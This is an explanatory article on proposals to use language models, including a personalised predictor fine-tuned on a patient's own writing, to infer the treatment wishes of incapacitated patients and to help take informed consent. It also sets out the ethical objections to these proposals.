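# Fine-tuned language models in surrogate decision-making and medical consent, and the role of the human in the loop

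## Deciding for patients who cannot, and taking consent from those who can

Surrogate decision-making means making medical decisions for a patient who cannot make them. Informed consent is the permission that a patient who can decide gives for a procedure after someone has explained it. Since 2023, bioethicists have proposed using language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for both. For patients who cannot decide, a model trained on their own writing and records would estimate what they would have wanted. For patients who can, a model would explain the procedure and answer questions about it. Most of these proposals keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must review or approve the model's output before it takes effect.

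*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married 26-year-old who collapses at home in cardiac arrest. Doctors resuscitate her, but her brain has gone too long without oxygen. Six months later, despite a long rehabilitation, she is in a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient may open her eyes but shows no sign of awareness. Artificial nutrition and hydration keep her alive, and the clinicians ask her family whether to continue them or to stop and let her die. S left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. The case closely resembles that of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman whose husband and parents fought in court for years over the same question before she died in 2005.

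S lacks decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular medical decision. Capacity depends on the decision, so a patient with dementia may be able to agree to a blood test but not to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. It can also return, as it often does after delirium. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when a key decision is due, as do 40–45% of psychiatric inpatients. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* (Baumann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) puts the share in intensive care above 95%.

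A surrogate, usually a relative, decides for a patient who cannot. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told the journalist Kusterbeck that he estimates about 20% of patients choose a surrogate in advance. For everyone else, clinicians in most US states work down a legal list of next of kin. Wendler also cited estimates that someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions.

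Surrogates decide for patients using two standards. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. A daughter deciding about dialysis for her comatose father, for example, asks what he would say, even if she would want something different for herself or for him. Under the best-interests standard, she should choose what is best for him overall. Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order of priority. The patient's expressed wishes come first. If there are none, the surrogate works out a presumed wish from the patient's values, past choices and remarks. The surrogate relies on best interests only if that fails or if the patient never had capacity. The two standards overlap in practice because, on most accounts, getting what one prefers is part of what is good for a person. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based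 Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, conclude that a surrogate has reason to give the patient's preferences considerable weight under either standard.

Substituted judgment takes priority where people value individual choice, but not everywhere. Some ethicists would give weight to the family's welfare even when it conflicts with what the patient wanted. Earp and colleagues leave this dispute open, but cite the argument that such conflicts may be rare because most people already care how their treatment affects their family.

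### Why written instructions so often fail

An advance directive might have settled the matter for S. In this document, a person with capacity records wishes for later treatment or names a surrogate. It ideally results from advance care planning, the wider process of discussing and recording such wishes before the person loses capacity. Most people never write one. *Approximately one in three US adults completes any type of advance directive* (2017), a review of 150 studies with 795,909 participants, put the completion rate at 36.7%. Rates are mostly far lower elsewhere. Baumann and colleagues cite a study of almost 13,000 intensive-care patients in 36 countries, in which 49% of the North American patients had a directive, compared with 13% of those in Central Europe and under 4% of those in Asia, Latin America, Australia and New Zealand, and northern and southern Europe.

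A directive also has to reach the people giving the treatment. In a German study that Baumann and colleagues review, 293 intensive-care patients said they had written one, but the hospital's records contained 93. In a Spanish survey of 331 intensive-care doctors and nurses, 91% did not check whether their patients had a directive.

Directives are also often vague or describe a different situation, because people write them years ahead, with little idea of which illness they will have or what its treatment will involve. Among 477 patients who died in intensive care at a German university hospital, 13% had a directive, and clinicians acted on only half of these. In the other half, they judged that the patient's condition did not meet the one described in the document. But researchers who later reviewed the medical records concluded that 89% of the patients with directives had met it. This gap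 is hard to explain by patients' lack of foresight alone, since doctors must also judge when wording such as "no hope of recovery" applies.

### How accurately surrogates predict, and what it costs them

Without a directive, the decision depends on how well the surrogate knows what the patient would want. The patient cannot confirm the surrogate's answer, so researchers have tested surrogates on hypothetical cases, with patients who still have capacity. In one study, patients were asked to imagine that a major stroke had left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months the doctor thought they were unlikely to wake. They then said whether they would want the doctor to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and the surrogate had to predict their reply without hearing it.

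Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies of this design in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, which gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than legally assigned next of kin, nor were surrogates more accurate if they had discussed treatment preferences with the patient.

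Earp and colleagues call surrogates' performance only slightly better than chance, but the interpretation of the 68% figure is disputed. It mostly concerns treatment needed to save or sustain life, which more than 90% of the scenarios involved. It may also overstate surrogates' accuracy. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, suggest that stressed and grieving relatives making real decisions may reason less well than volunteers answering a questionnaire. They add that in several studies physicians predicted patients' wishes even less accurately than surrogates did. The benchmark is also imperfect, because what a healthy person says about an imagined coma may differ from what she would choose in a real situation.

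The role can also do lasting harm to the surrogate. Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, gathered 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates, more than half of them family members. In the quantitative studies, at least a third of surrogates suffered a negative emotional burden from making the decisions, typically for months and sometimes for years. They most often reported stress, guilt, and doubt about whether they had made the right decision. Nine of the studies also reported benefits for a few surrogates, such as satisfaction at having supported the patient. These findings call for some caution because 32 of the 40 studies collected data in the United States and some could not separate the effect of deciding from that of grief. But later work in intensive care is consistent with them. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* cites research that found surrogates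 there to be at high risk of long-term anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, with decisions about life support among the most distressing.

Wendler and Rid found that surrogates often said their burden was lighter when they knew which treatment the patient would have wanted. In one earlier study, a surrogate said she had no regrets because "I was carrying out her wishes". If uncertainty causes much of this distress, a tool that reduced it might help the family as well as the patient.

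### The patient preference predictor

The first such tool was statistical and did not use a language model. In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether the preferences of similar people might predict a patient's wishes as well as a relative could. They imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If a database showed that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, this would be strong evidence that he would refuse them too.

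No such database existed, so they tested a much cruder rule built from opinion surveys of the American public. Without considering who the patient was, the rule predicted that they would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are above 68% probably because the scenarios suitable for the comparison were easier.

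*Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) turned this into a full proposal for a patient preference predictor (PPP), an algorithm that infers a patient's wishes from the survey answers of similar people. Building it would start with a survey of 110 to 130 questions, given to a representative sample of adults. Most of the questions would cover respondents' age, sex, education, income, religion, fear of death, time spent in hospital and contact with incapacitated people. A few would ask about general goals, such as whether they would rather live longer or live better. The rest would present 10 to 20 scenarios in which the respondent has lost capacity. Each scenario would specify how severe the mental impairment is, how burdensome the treatment would be, what condition the patient might end up in, how likely that is and how long it would last. Respondents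 would say whether they wanted the treatment and how strongly.

Statisticians would then work out how the personal characteristics correlate with the choices, and summarise the correlations in a model that gives a probability for someone who never took the survey. Rid and Wendler left the choice of method open. A common one for yes-or-no outcomes is logistic regression, which here would take the form

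p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

where p is the probability that the patient wants the treatment, each x is a feature of the patient or the situation, and each b is a weight that the survey data supply. Their own example is a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The clinician enters these facts. If the model returned, say, p = 0.2, the clinician could tell the family that about four in five people like her would refuse.

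How the family uses that number is a separate choice. Funer and Hempeler list the three roles that Rid and Wendler envisaged for the prediction: it could simply inform the discussion, serve as a weak default that the team follows unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a strong default that the team follows unless there is compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. The public seems open to the idea in some form. In a survey of 1,169 people that Refolo and colleagues describe, 78.9% said they would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them incapacitated.

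Rid and Wendler hypothesized that the PPP would predict patients' preferences more accurately than surrogates do, and called for a pilot study. They reasoned that average preferences already predict as well as surrogates do and that personal characteristics are known to influence preferences, so a model that added those characteristics should do better. They also saw practical weaknesses. Relatives would have to supply much of the information about the patient, and they may be as wrong about how religious she was as they are about her wishes. A more awkward problem is that people who refuse to think about incapacity are likely to avoid the survey and are also the least likely to leave a directive, so the PPP could be least reliable for the patients who most need it.

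Even if an accurate PPP showed that most young women of S's background would refuse tube feeding, S could be one of those who would not. To address this possibility, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, the P4, which would be a language model fine-tuned on data from or about one patient.

### Informed consent, and who takes it

Patients with capacity decide for themselves, and clinicians owe them a fair chance to decide well. Ethicists usually break informed consent into disclosure, understanding and voluntariness, with capacity as a precondition. When a surgeon offers to remove a woman's gallbladder because of painful stones, for example, disclosure means telling her what the operation involves, what it is likely to achieve, what can go wrong (including a small risk of injury to the bile duct) and what the alternatives are, such as leaving the gallbladder in place. Understanding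 means that she grasps this well enough to apply it to her own life. If she signs because she believes the operation is urgent when it could safely wait a year, her consent is poor even if the disclosure was complete. Voluntariness means that she chooses without coercion or manipulation. Being handed the consent form ten minutes before the anaesthetic makes her choice somewhat less free.

The consent-taker explains the procedure, answers the patient's questions and records the consent. This is often a junior doctor rather than the surgeon who will perform the operation. The surgeon is in the operating theatre or the clinic, while the junior doctor is already on the ward with the patient, and the hospital needs a signed form before the day's operations can start. Consent is called delegated when the consent-taker will not perform the procedure. Many health systems allow this, provided that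 the delegate knows enough about the procedure to explain it.

In practice, that proviso is often not met. Junior doctors rotate between specialties every few months and may well take consent for operations they have never performed or even seen. They can list the common complications, but may not be able to tell a patient how often these happen in their hospital or why the surgeon prefers one technique to another. They are also busy, and patients who notice this may not ask their questions. Bioethicists who would give part of this conversation to a language model are comparing it with a consultation like this, more than with an unhurried conversation with the surgeon.

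### What a language model does

A language model is a program that continues text. It breaks text into words or pieces of words and calculates how probable each possible next piece is. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until it has produced a whole answer. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters. Developers set these through training, in which they run the model on enormous quantities of text and adjust the parameters bit by bit to improve its predictions. They then use examples and human ratings to train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that a fluent answer is true, and Earp and colleagues warn that a model can word a statement very confidently whether or not it is right.

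Fine-tuning, few-shot prompting and retrieval can each make a general model useful for one patient or one hospital. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts, such as S's emails. Earp and colleagues describe it as exposing the last few layers of the network to the new texts; other methods adjust all the parameters, or a small added set. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user puts some examples into the input, perhaps five questions about treatment with the answers S once gave, and then asks a sixth. In retrieval, software searches stored records for relevant passages, such as a remark S made to her doctor about a relative on a ventilator, and shows them to the family or passes them to a model along with the question. The choice of method affects what people can check. S's husband and parents could read a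 retrieved remark and argue about what she meant by it. Fine-tuning spreads the influence of any one email across the parameters, which makes it difficult to trace a prediction back to that email.

Whichever technique developers use, the two applications differ morally. A prediction about S stands in for a decision she can no longer make. She cannot hear, correct or reject it, and if it is wrong, she may be kept alive or allowed to die against her wishes without anyone ever finding out. A model that explains a gallbladder operation informs a patient who can still decide for herself. She can ask again, demand to see the surgeon, or refuse. A false or slanted explanation could still harm her by steering her decision without her noticing, and the signature on the form would look the same.

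## The case for a language model fine-tuned on the patient

Earp and colleagues proposed the P4 in 2024, before anyone had built one. They knew of no attempts to infer treatment preferences with a language model apart from their own informal experiments. The twelve authors included Rid and Wendler, who had designed the PPP, and one aim was to answer the complaint that the PPP predicts a patient's wishes from those of similar people. Lamanna and Byrne's "autonomy algorithm", suggested in 2018, was open to much the same complaint because it would have relied on the health records and social media profiles of whole populations. The P4 would start from one person's words and records. Earp and colleagues thought that, with enough of this material, a model could serve as a "digital psychological twin" that relatives and clinicians could question about the decision they faced.

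### What the model would learn from

Earp and colleagues describe five versions, which developers could combine:

1. A model trained on text the patient has already written, such as emails, blog posts and social media posts, along with traces of past choices, such as treatment decisions in her health record or her Facebook "likes". All of this has to be stored as writing, so the authors suggest that doctors could, with permission, record and transcribe their conversations with patients.
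2. A model trained on the patient's answers, given while she has capacity, to questions about hypothetical treatments. This amounts to the PPP survey for a single person. She might answer the questions at a check-up or in a waiting room.
3. A model trained on choice experiments, in which the patient repeatedly picks between two options that trade one good against another. She might choose between two years at home in some pain and four years in a nursing home without it, and then face the same choice with three years instead of four. The point at which she switches shows how much life she would give up to stay at home. The authors hope that such experiments, perhaps in the form of a phone game, would bring out values that people cannot easily report when asked.
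4. A model trained on what relatives and friends say about the patient's wishes, most likely after she has lost capacity. Developers could use their answers in place of her own material or alongside it.
5. A model trained on any of these, but starting from a base model that developers have already trained on population data, such as the PPP's survey answers.

The easiest data to get are the least relevant. Many adults leave years of emails behind, but few of those emails mention ventilators or feeding tubes. The model would have to work from hints, such as how S wrote about a disabled cousin or about being looked after when she was ill. Questionnaires and choice experiments cover treatment directly, but people have to complete them in advance, and most people never complete an advance directive. Earp and colleagues accept that the same barriers would apply here, but reply that emails and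 posts could still be somewhat useful where nothing better exists. Relatives' answers require no preparation by the patient, but using them would reintroduce the mistakes about her wishes that the P4 is supposed to reduce.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) have since suggested another possible source, a spoken interview in which an AI asks each person about their medical values. They take the idea from researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who used two-hour interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. They also note that current models can learn from sound and video, which might capture some of what a transcript leaves out.

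### What it would predict

The P4 would estimate S's treatment preferences, such as whether she would want to continue tube feeding. It would also estimate her process preferences, which are her wishes about how decisions are made for her and who makes them. She might want her husband to decide alone, or want him and her parents to agree. Families cannot safely assume that they know these wishes. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still prioritized involving their family after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want. Some patients care more about sparing their relatives the burden of deciding.

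The model would also estimate how certain S was about each preference and how strongly she held it. These estimates matter when her preferences conflict. If she leaned slightly towards stopping the feeding but cared a great deal about her family not falling out over it, the clinicians would have a reason to give the family more time.

A prediction of 55% in favour of feeding could mean that S was torn, or that she had firm views that her emails don't mention. The family would want to know which, because searching for more evidence is worthwhile only in the second case. The P4 proposal calls for the model to state its confidence, and suggests that this would also give a more realistic picture of patients who were themselves unsure. But a single percentage cannot distinguish S's uncertainty from the model's, so a developer would have to find a way to report each one.

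### How fine-tuning would work

Fine-tuning begins with a general model that can already write and answer medical questions. The developer gathers the patient's texts. The training software then runs the model over each text and records how probable the model rated each word or piece of a word that the patient actually wrote, given what came before it. These probabilities, multiplied together, give the probability of the whole text. The software combines the results for all the texts into one number, the loss:

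L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (−log p_θ(xᵢ))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ is one of the patient's texts, p_θ(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to that text, and wᵢ is that text's weight, set by the developer. The negative logarithm grows as the probability falls.

Suppose S once wrote to a friend that she would hate to be "kept going by machines". If the general model gives "machines" a probability of 0.05 at that point, the word adds about 3.0 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Training that raises the probability to 0.5 cuts this to about 0.7. The software calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each adjustable parameter would lower the loss, moves the parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats the process many times. As a result, the model assigns higher probabilities to S's phrases and, if the method works as hoped, also learns the attitudes behind them.

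If all the weights are set to 1, each word of an email about a parcel counts as much as each word of an email about a dying grandmother. To correct this, Earp and colleagues propose varying the number of training epochs, or passes through a set of texts. If the software goes through S's health questionnaire five times for every pass through her shopping history, each questionnaire answer enters the sum five times, as if its weight were 5.

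Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved that repeating a text and raising its weight are equivalent when the software calculates each adjustment to the model from the whole dataset. In practice the software uses small random batches, which make the two methods behave differently. In their experiments on machine translation, repetition made the model learn faster but also made it more likely to overfit, or fit the repeated examples too closely and do worse on new ones. They got better results by repeating the scarce examples heavily at first and then cutting back.

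Their scarcest language pair still had about 76,000 training examples, and a patient would supply far less medical data. Twenty questionnaire answers of 50 words each come to 1,000 words, while the patient's emails might run to 500,000. To give the two equal influence, a developer would have to weight the answers 500 times as heavily. A model trained 500 times on the same 20 answers might well memorize them without getting better at predicting the patient's answer to a new question.

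Earp and colleagues had in mind training the last few layers of the network, but developers now more often use adapters, small sets of new parameters that are trained while the original ones stay frozen. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, call the best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the standard approach for large models. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, so the model calculates with W + XYᵀ. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while X and Y with eight columns each hold 65,536 in total, or about 0.4% as many. *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on choosing which layers to adapt, notes that most such methods put adapters in every layer, so a patient's data would influence the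 whole network rather than only the last few layers.

Adapters make the P4 look more practical than it did in 2024. Ordinary fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 128 gigabytes of graphics memory, but with adapters, individuals can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. An adapter is often 1–2% of the size of the model, and users can swap one for another. A hospital could therefore keep one general model and a small adapter for each patient on its own computers, without sending anyone's emails to an outside company.

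According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), researchers have found that models fine-tuned with LoRA stay closer to what they learned in their original training, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely. LoRA should therefore help a P4 retain its general medical knowledge, but it could also leave the model closer to majority opinion, which is a drawback for patients with unusual views. Starke and Jox raised this concern when they objected that a P4 might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues replied in 2026 that the number of layers and epochs determines how far the personal data prevail, and that only testing can show which settings work.

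That testing has barely begun. In the same paper, the authors report that they are working on a detailed prototype but have not finished or formally tested it. Some of them have a project page at the National University of Singapore's medical school, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. It describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns from structured scenarios, rather than old emails, how someone's priorities, such as longevity, comfort and independence, shift with the circumstances, and then shows which values lie behind each suggestion. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tried out an early prototype, which the page mentions, with 15 people. The participants entered their preferences on a form, and GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, predicted whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios. They agreed with 86.7% of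 its answers. This is encouraging for the questionnaire version of the P4, but it is little evidence of whether fine-tuning on a personal archive would work.

### What the P4 is meant to do better than the PPP

Earp and colleagues claim that the P4 would probably predict more accurately than the PPP, especially for unusual people. The PPP can be right about S only if she is like others of her age, sex and background. They argue that a model trained on enough of her own words could be right even if she is unlike them.

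When the proposal was published, the evidence for it came from outside medicine. Language models had predicted people's film ratings from their earlier ratings, and their answers to one survey from their answers to others. A model fine-tuned on the published papers of three of the proposal's proponents appeared to pick up their style and ways of arguing, and another, trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, produced convincing answers to new questions in his manner. The proponents concede that it is "no small leap" from film ratings to decisions about life and death. Imitating Dennett's writing is also quite different from predicting his choices. The claim that a patient need not resemble anyone else seems too strong, because when her own texts do not address a question, the model has to rely on general patterns it learned from other people's writing. For a patient with typical views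 and few records, the PPP could easily be more accurate than the fine-tuned model.

Proponents of the P4 also claim that it would handle a wider range of decisions than the PPP. The PPP is likely to be most reliable for the scenarios in its survey, of which Rid and Wendler planned 10 to 20. A survey question about antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced dementia offers limited help with a leg amputation after a car crash. Earp and colleagues expect a P4 to infer the underlying structure of someone's preferences from everything she has written and apply it to situations that no survey covered. For example, a woman who gave up a well-paid job to keep dancing, and wrote about why, has revealed something relevant to the amputation. That ability would be useful because actual cases rarely match prepared ones. But the further a prediction goes beyond the patient's recorded views, the harder it is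 to check against what she said.

For its proponents, the P4's central advantage is that its predictions would reflect the patient's own reasons. Critics of the PPP had objected that a guess based on a patient's age and education does not respect her autonomy, even when it is correct. The P4's proponents do not accept every such objection, but they argue that all of them have less force against a system that uses what the patient herself wrote.

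A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) can draw on a patient's reasons more easily than it can show them. Earp and colleagues suggest that the most important improvement might be a P4 that could at least identify the statements or behaviour behind its prediction. In their 2026 example, the system might report that in June 1990 a patient named John emailed a friend whose father could not communicate after a stroke, and wrote that he would never want to live on in that state. Relatives would need to find the email, because a language model can invent one, and could then discuss whether John meant it. The 2024 paper mentions LIME, a program that varies a model's input and records how the output changes. LIME might show which words in the clinician's question affected the answer, but it would not lead back to John's email if the model had learned from it during training, because the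 email would no longer be part of the input.

The 2026 paper adds benefits that do not depend on a P4 being more accurate than surrogates. A P4 could be more up to date than a relative who has not spoken to the patient for months. It could give some personal guidance about patients who have no relatives. It could also draft an advance directive for someone who still has capacity, an idea the paper credits to Ballantyne and Style. This last use avoids the main difficulty with the proposal, because the patient can correct wrong predictions.

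### The choice she would make, or the one her values support

The claim that a P4 predicts what the patient would choose is ambiguous, because fear or exhaustion sometimes leads people to choose against their own values. Schwan, a commentator on the 2024 paper, asked whether the P4 should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values and commitments.

Earp and colleagues argue that the model should aim at the patient's values rather than the choice she would have made. Their example is a patient with a morbid fear of needles, who always refused intravenous drugs while she had capacity. Now that she lacks capacity, they argue, clinicians should not withhold such a drug merely because the fear would have made her refuse it. The treatment should fit her deeper preferences, and she may have wanted very much to live. In most cases, they add, a patient's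 values and her predicted choice favor the same treatment. *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) had moved toward this view a year earlier, stating that the P4 aims at "deeper values and preferences—not mere surface choices", although it also describes the P4 as predicting which option the patient would choose.

The needle example is persuasive, partly because most people with such a phobia would be glad to be rid of it. But the clarification makes the P4 harder to build. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict what the patient wrote and did. If her record shows that she refused a drip three times, a well-trained model will predict a fourth refusal, and that would be a correct prediction of her behaviour. To predict her values instead, a developer would have to give those refusals less weight, or the clinician would have to ask what she would want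 if she were not afraid. Either way, someone has to decide that she refused out of fear and not conviction.

It is often unclear whether a patient's fear reflects her values. Suppose S had written several times that the thought of depending on others for washing and feeding horrified her. Her husband might call this one of her firmest values, while her parents might call it the ordinary dread of a healthy young woman who had never met a happy disabled person. One way to decide is to ask whether she stood by the feeling when she reflected on it. A personal archive has an advantage over a survey here, because people comment on their own fears in what they write. A patient who wrote "I know it's silly, but I can't look at a needle" has given her family reason to treat her refusal of an injection as fear rather than as a considered value.

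The clarification also complicates testing. The 2026 paper proposes testing a P4 by asking people with capacity what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios and comparing their answers with its predictions. This measures choices rather than values. If a participant with a needle phobia says that she would refuse the drip, a P4 that correctly predicted that her values favor accepting it would be marked wrong. The test is still worth doing, since values and choices mostly agree, but it cannot show whether the P4 succeeds in the cases that prompted the clarification.

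### The authors' conditions for using it

The P4 would be used only when other sources had failed to settle a decision. In the 2025 paper, Earp and colleagues give priority to the decisions of patients who have capacity. For patients who lack it, an advance directive comes next, and surrogates turn to the patient's inferred values only if no directive settles the matter.

Use of a P4 should be voluntary. Earp and colleagues want people to be asked in advance whether they want one, which data it may use, and how much weight its predictions should have compared with their relatives' views. If someone rules out her social media posts from ten years ago because she has changed, developers should leave them out. Surrogates may also decline to use the P4, unless the patient left binding instructions. According to the 2026 paper, though, the presumption should be in favor of using a P4 if the family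 knows that the patient wanted one.

Most patients will have left no such permission, at least in the early years. The authors would then seek consent from the surrogate. They also list other options, including using only public material, proceeding without consent and not proceeding at all. In 2024 they declined to choose among these, saying only that early use should follow existing law and ethical standards. By 2026 they wanted explicit consent from the patient or a proxy for each type of data.

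Families could not judge the P4's uncertainty from its wording, so the proposal also includes giving them and clinicians confidence intervals and an explanation of what such models do badly. The hope is that this would reduce over-reliance, the tendency to follow a system's output when one's own judgment or the evidence should lead one to reject it.

Finally, the P4 should supplement surrogates, not replace them. It would be one source of evidence, and the family and medical team would remain responsible for the decision. A reviewer of the 2026 paper doubted that this would hold in practice, warning that surrogates might feel obliged to use even an optional tool. Earp and colleagues agreed that this could happen and recommended starting with small, controlled studies that measure whether people feel pressure to defer. The paper discloses that one of its authors, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong,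 owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc., which readers may want to consider when weighing the authors' optimism.

### S, from data to advice

S left little of the data that would make a P4 easy to build. She wrote no directive, and nothing suggests that she ever answered a questionnaire about treatment or took part in a choice experiment. The model would have to be trained on her emails, messages and posts, her health record, and whatever her relatives can add. Six months after her cardiac arrest, there is time to spend a few days preparing this data. In an emergency, the clinicians would have to use a PPP or a model that already existed.

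They would first need permission. Where the law ranks next of kin, her husband would usually give it, but he is also a party to the dispute. He could release the emails she sent to him and hold back the ones she sent to her parents. A careful hospital would ask both sides to agree on the material before anyone saw a result.

The developer would then turn the material into text and remove what other people had written, so that the model did not learn her husband's replies as if they were hers. The developer would give passages about illness, disability and death more weight than online orders. The relatives' answers are harder to weight, because her husband and parents would describe her differently, and the weights could settle the question they are arguing about. The developer could leave these answers out, or train the model with and without them and report both results.

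Once the model was fine-tuned, the clinician would give it a description of S's condition, her chances of recovery and what tube feeding involves, and ask it what she would want. Small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer, so the 2026 paper suggests that users choose only from well-tested prompts. It would also make sense to ask the question in several ways and see whether the answers agree.

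The 2024 paper describes a hypothetical result that goes against the statistics. For example, a PPP might find that 20% of women like S would want to continue the feeding, while the P4 puts the chance for S herself at 70% (both numbers are invented). The P4 also predicts that she would have wanted her husband and parents to decide together, and that this mattered more to her than whether the feeding continued. It cites an email from two years earlier in which she wrote that the family of a colleague in a coma had given up too soon.

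The clinician would present this as evidence and say openly that it depends heavily on one email, which the family could read. Her parents might feel the email confirmed what they had always believed. Her husband might point out that the colleague had been in a coma for nine days, and that S had said something quite different to him when her grandmother was dying. Proponents of the P4 would welcome his objection, because a surrogate who disagrees with the prediction has to explain why. His explanation might reveal a conversation that S never wrote down, or it might show that he is exhausted and wants it to end. The family and the clinicians would still make the decision, but they could now discuss S's own words as well as their memories of her.

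## The objection that an accurate prediction does not respect autonomy

If the P4 was right about S and her family followed its prediction, she would get the treatment she would have chosen. Several ethicists deny that this would be enough to respect her autonomy, meaning roughly her right to run her life by her own judgment. Their objection applies even to a model that is never wrong. Earp and colleagues, who support the P4, agree in their 2025 paper that respecting someone's autonomy involves more than satisfying her preferences, but they and the critics disagree about what else it involves.

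### Statistics about similar people

Critics first raised the objection against the PPP. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compared it with a puzzle from legal scholarship. A blue bus hits Jane's car, and the court must decide only who owned it. Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in the city, and Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable eyewitness says it was a Red Bus Company bus. In a civil case, Jane has to show only that Blue Bus Company more likely than not owned the bus. If the eyewitness is right 80% of the time, the probability that it did falls from 99% to about 96%. Yet most American courts would not find against the company, and most legal scholars think that raising its share to 999 buses in 1,000 would make no difference. They want evidence about this particular bus, such as a second eyewitness.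 Without it, Jane has only what lawyers call naked statistical evidence.

Sharadin then imagines a use of the PPP that nobody recommends. A patient's advance directive refuses palliative care for exactly the condition she is now in. The hospital's ethics board finds that 99.94% of people with her demographic characteristics would want this care and concludes that she must really want it too, so the doctors provide it.

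She seems to have a serious complaint, but it is hard to say what it is. People sometimes misjudge their own preferences. If 1% of people wrote down the opposite of what they want, there would still be a 94% chance, given the board's figure, that this patient wants the care. She therefore cannot complain that the doctors made her less likely to get what she wants. Sharadin argues that she also cannot complain simply that they ignored her directive, if she wrote it only to make sure she got what she wanted.

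One explanation for the unease is that the doctors treated her preferences as fixed by her age, sex and education, when she could form and revise them for her own reasons. Sharadin also sketches a debunking explanation, that the unease may come from assuming her demographic traits caused her preferences. Nobody has to accept that assumption, because a correlation can help predict what she wants without implying a cause. He concludes only that anyone who thinks naked statistics are a serious problem in court should also worry about them in medical decisions.

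The philosopher Stephen John is more concerned about which categories the predictor uses. He thinks a prediction fully respects a patient only if it relies on categories she would use in thinking about herself. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, illustrates this with a religious man who would want a predictor to consider his religion but not his ethnicity. A sister may guess wrong more often than the PPP, but she at least tries to think as the patient would. John grants that getting the treatment right is also part of respecting the patient, so he sees the PPP as creating a conflict between two parts of respect.

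Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler answered both objections in 2022, in a defence of the PPP that Mainz calls convincing. Against the legal analogy, they point out that the evidence in a trial has to overcome a presumption in the defendant's favour. The PPP is for cases in which nobody knows what the patient wanted and neither option is clearly better medically, so there is usually no such presumption. Only a strong default would let the prediction settle the matter regardless of what the family knows. The prediction seems least objectionable when statistics are the only evidence, because the patient has no relatives and left no trace of her wishes.

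Against John, they distinguish evidence from reasons. If people born in the American Midwest more often refuse aggressive treatment at the end of life, a patient's birthplace is evidence of what she wants, but nobody is proposing it as a reason to withhold treatment from her. They also imagine a game show in which a contestant wins a million dollars if his wife correctly guesses all his treatment preferences. He would want her to use whatever method worked best, whether or not she reasoned as he would. This is a good argument about prediction, but it leaves out much of what troubles John, because the wife is not deciding anything for her husband.

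These replies are persuasive as long as the PPP is one piece of evidence among several. Sharadin's case depends on overriding a directive, but the proponents of both predictors rank directives above any prediction. The P4 is less open to the objection because it would draw on S's own words and choices. But personal data can be statistical too, and Jardas and colleagues note that lawyers raise a similar objection to evidence about how often a person has acted in a certain way before. If a P4 predicts from S's refusal of three earlier drips that she would refuse another, she can no longer complain that it judges her by what other people chose, though she could still complain that it assumes she would not have changed her mind.

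### A model that does not grasp her reasons

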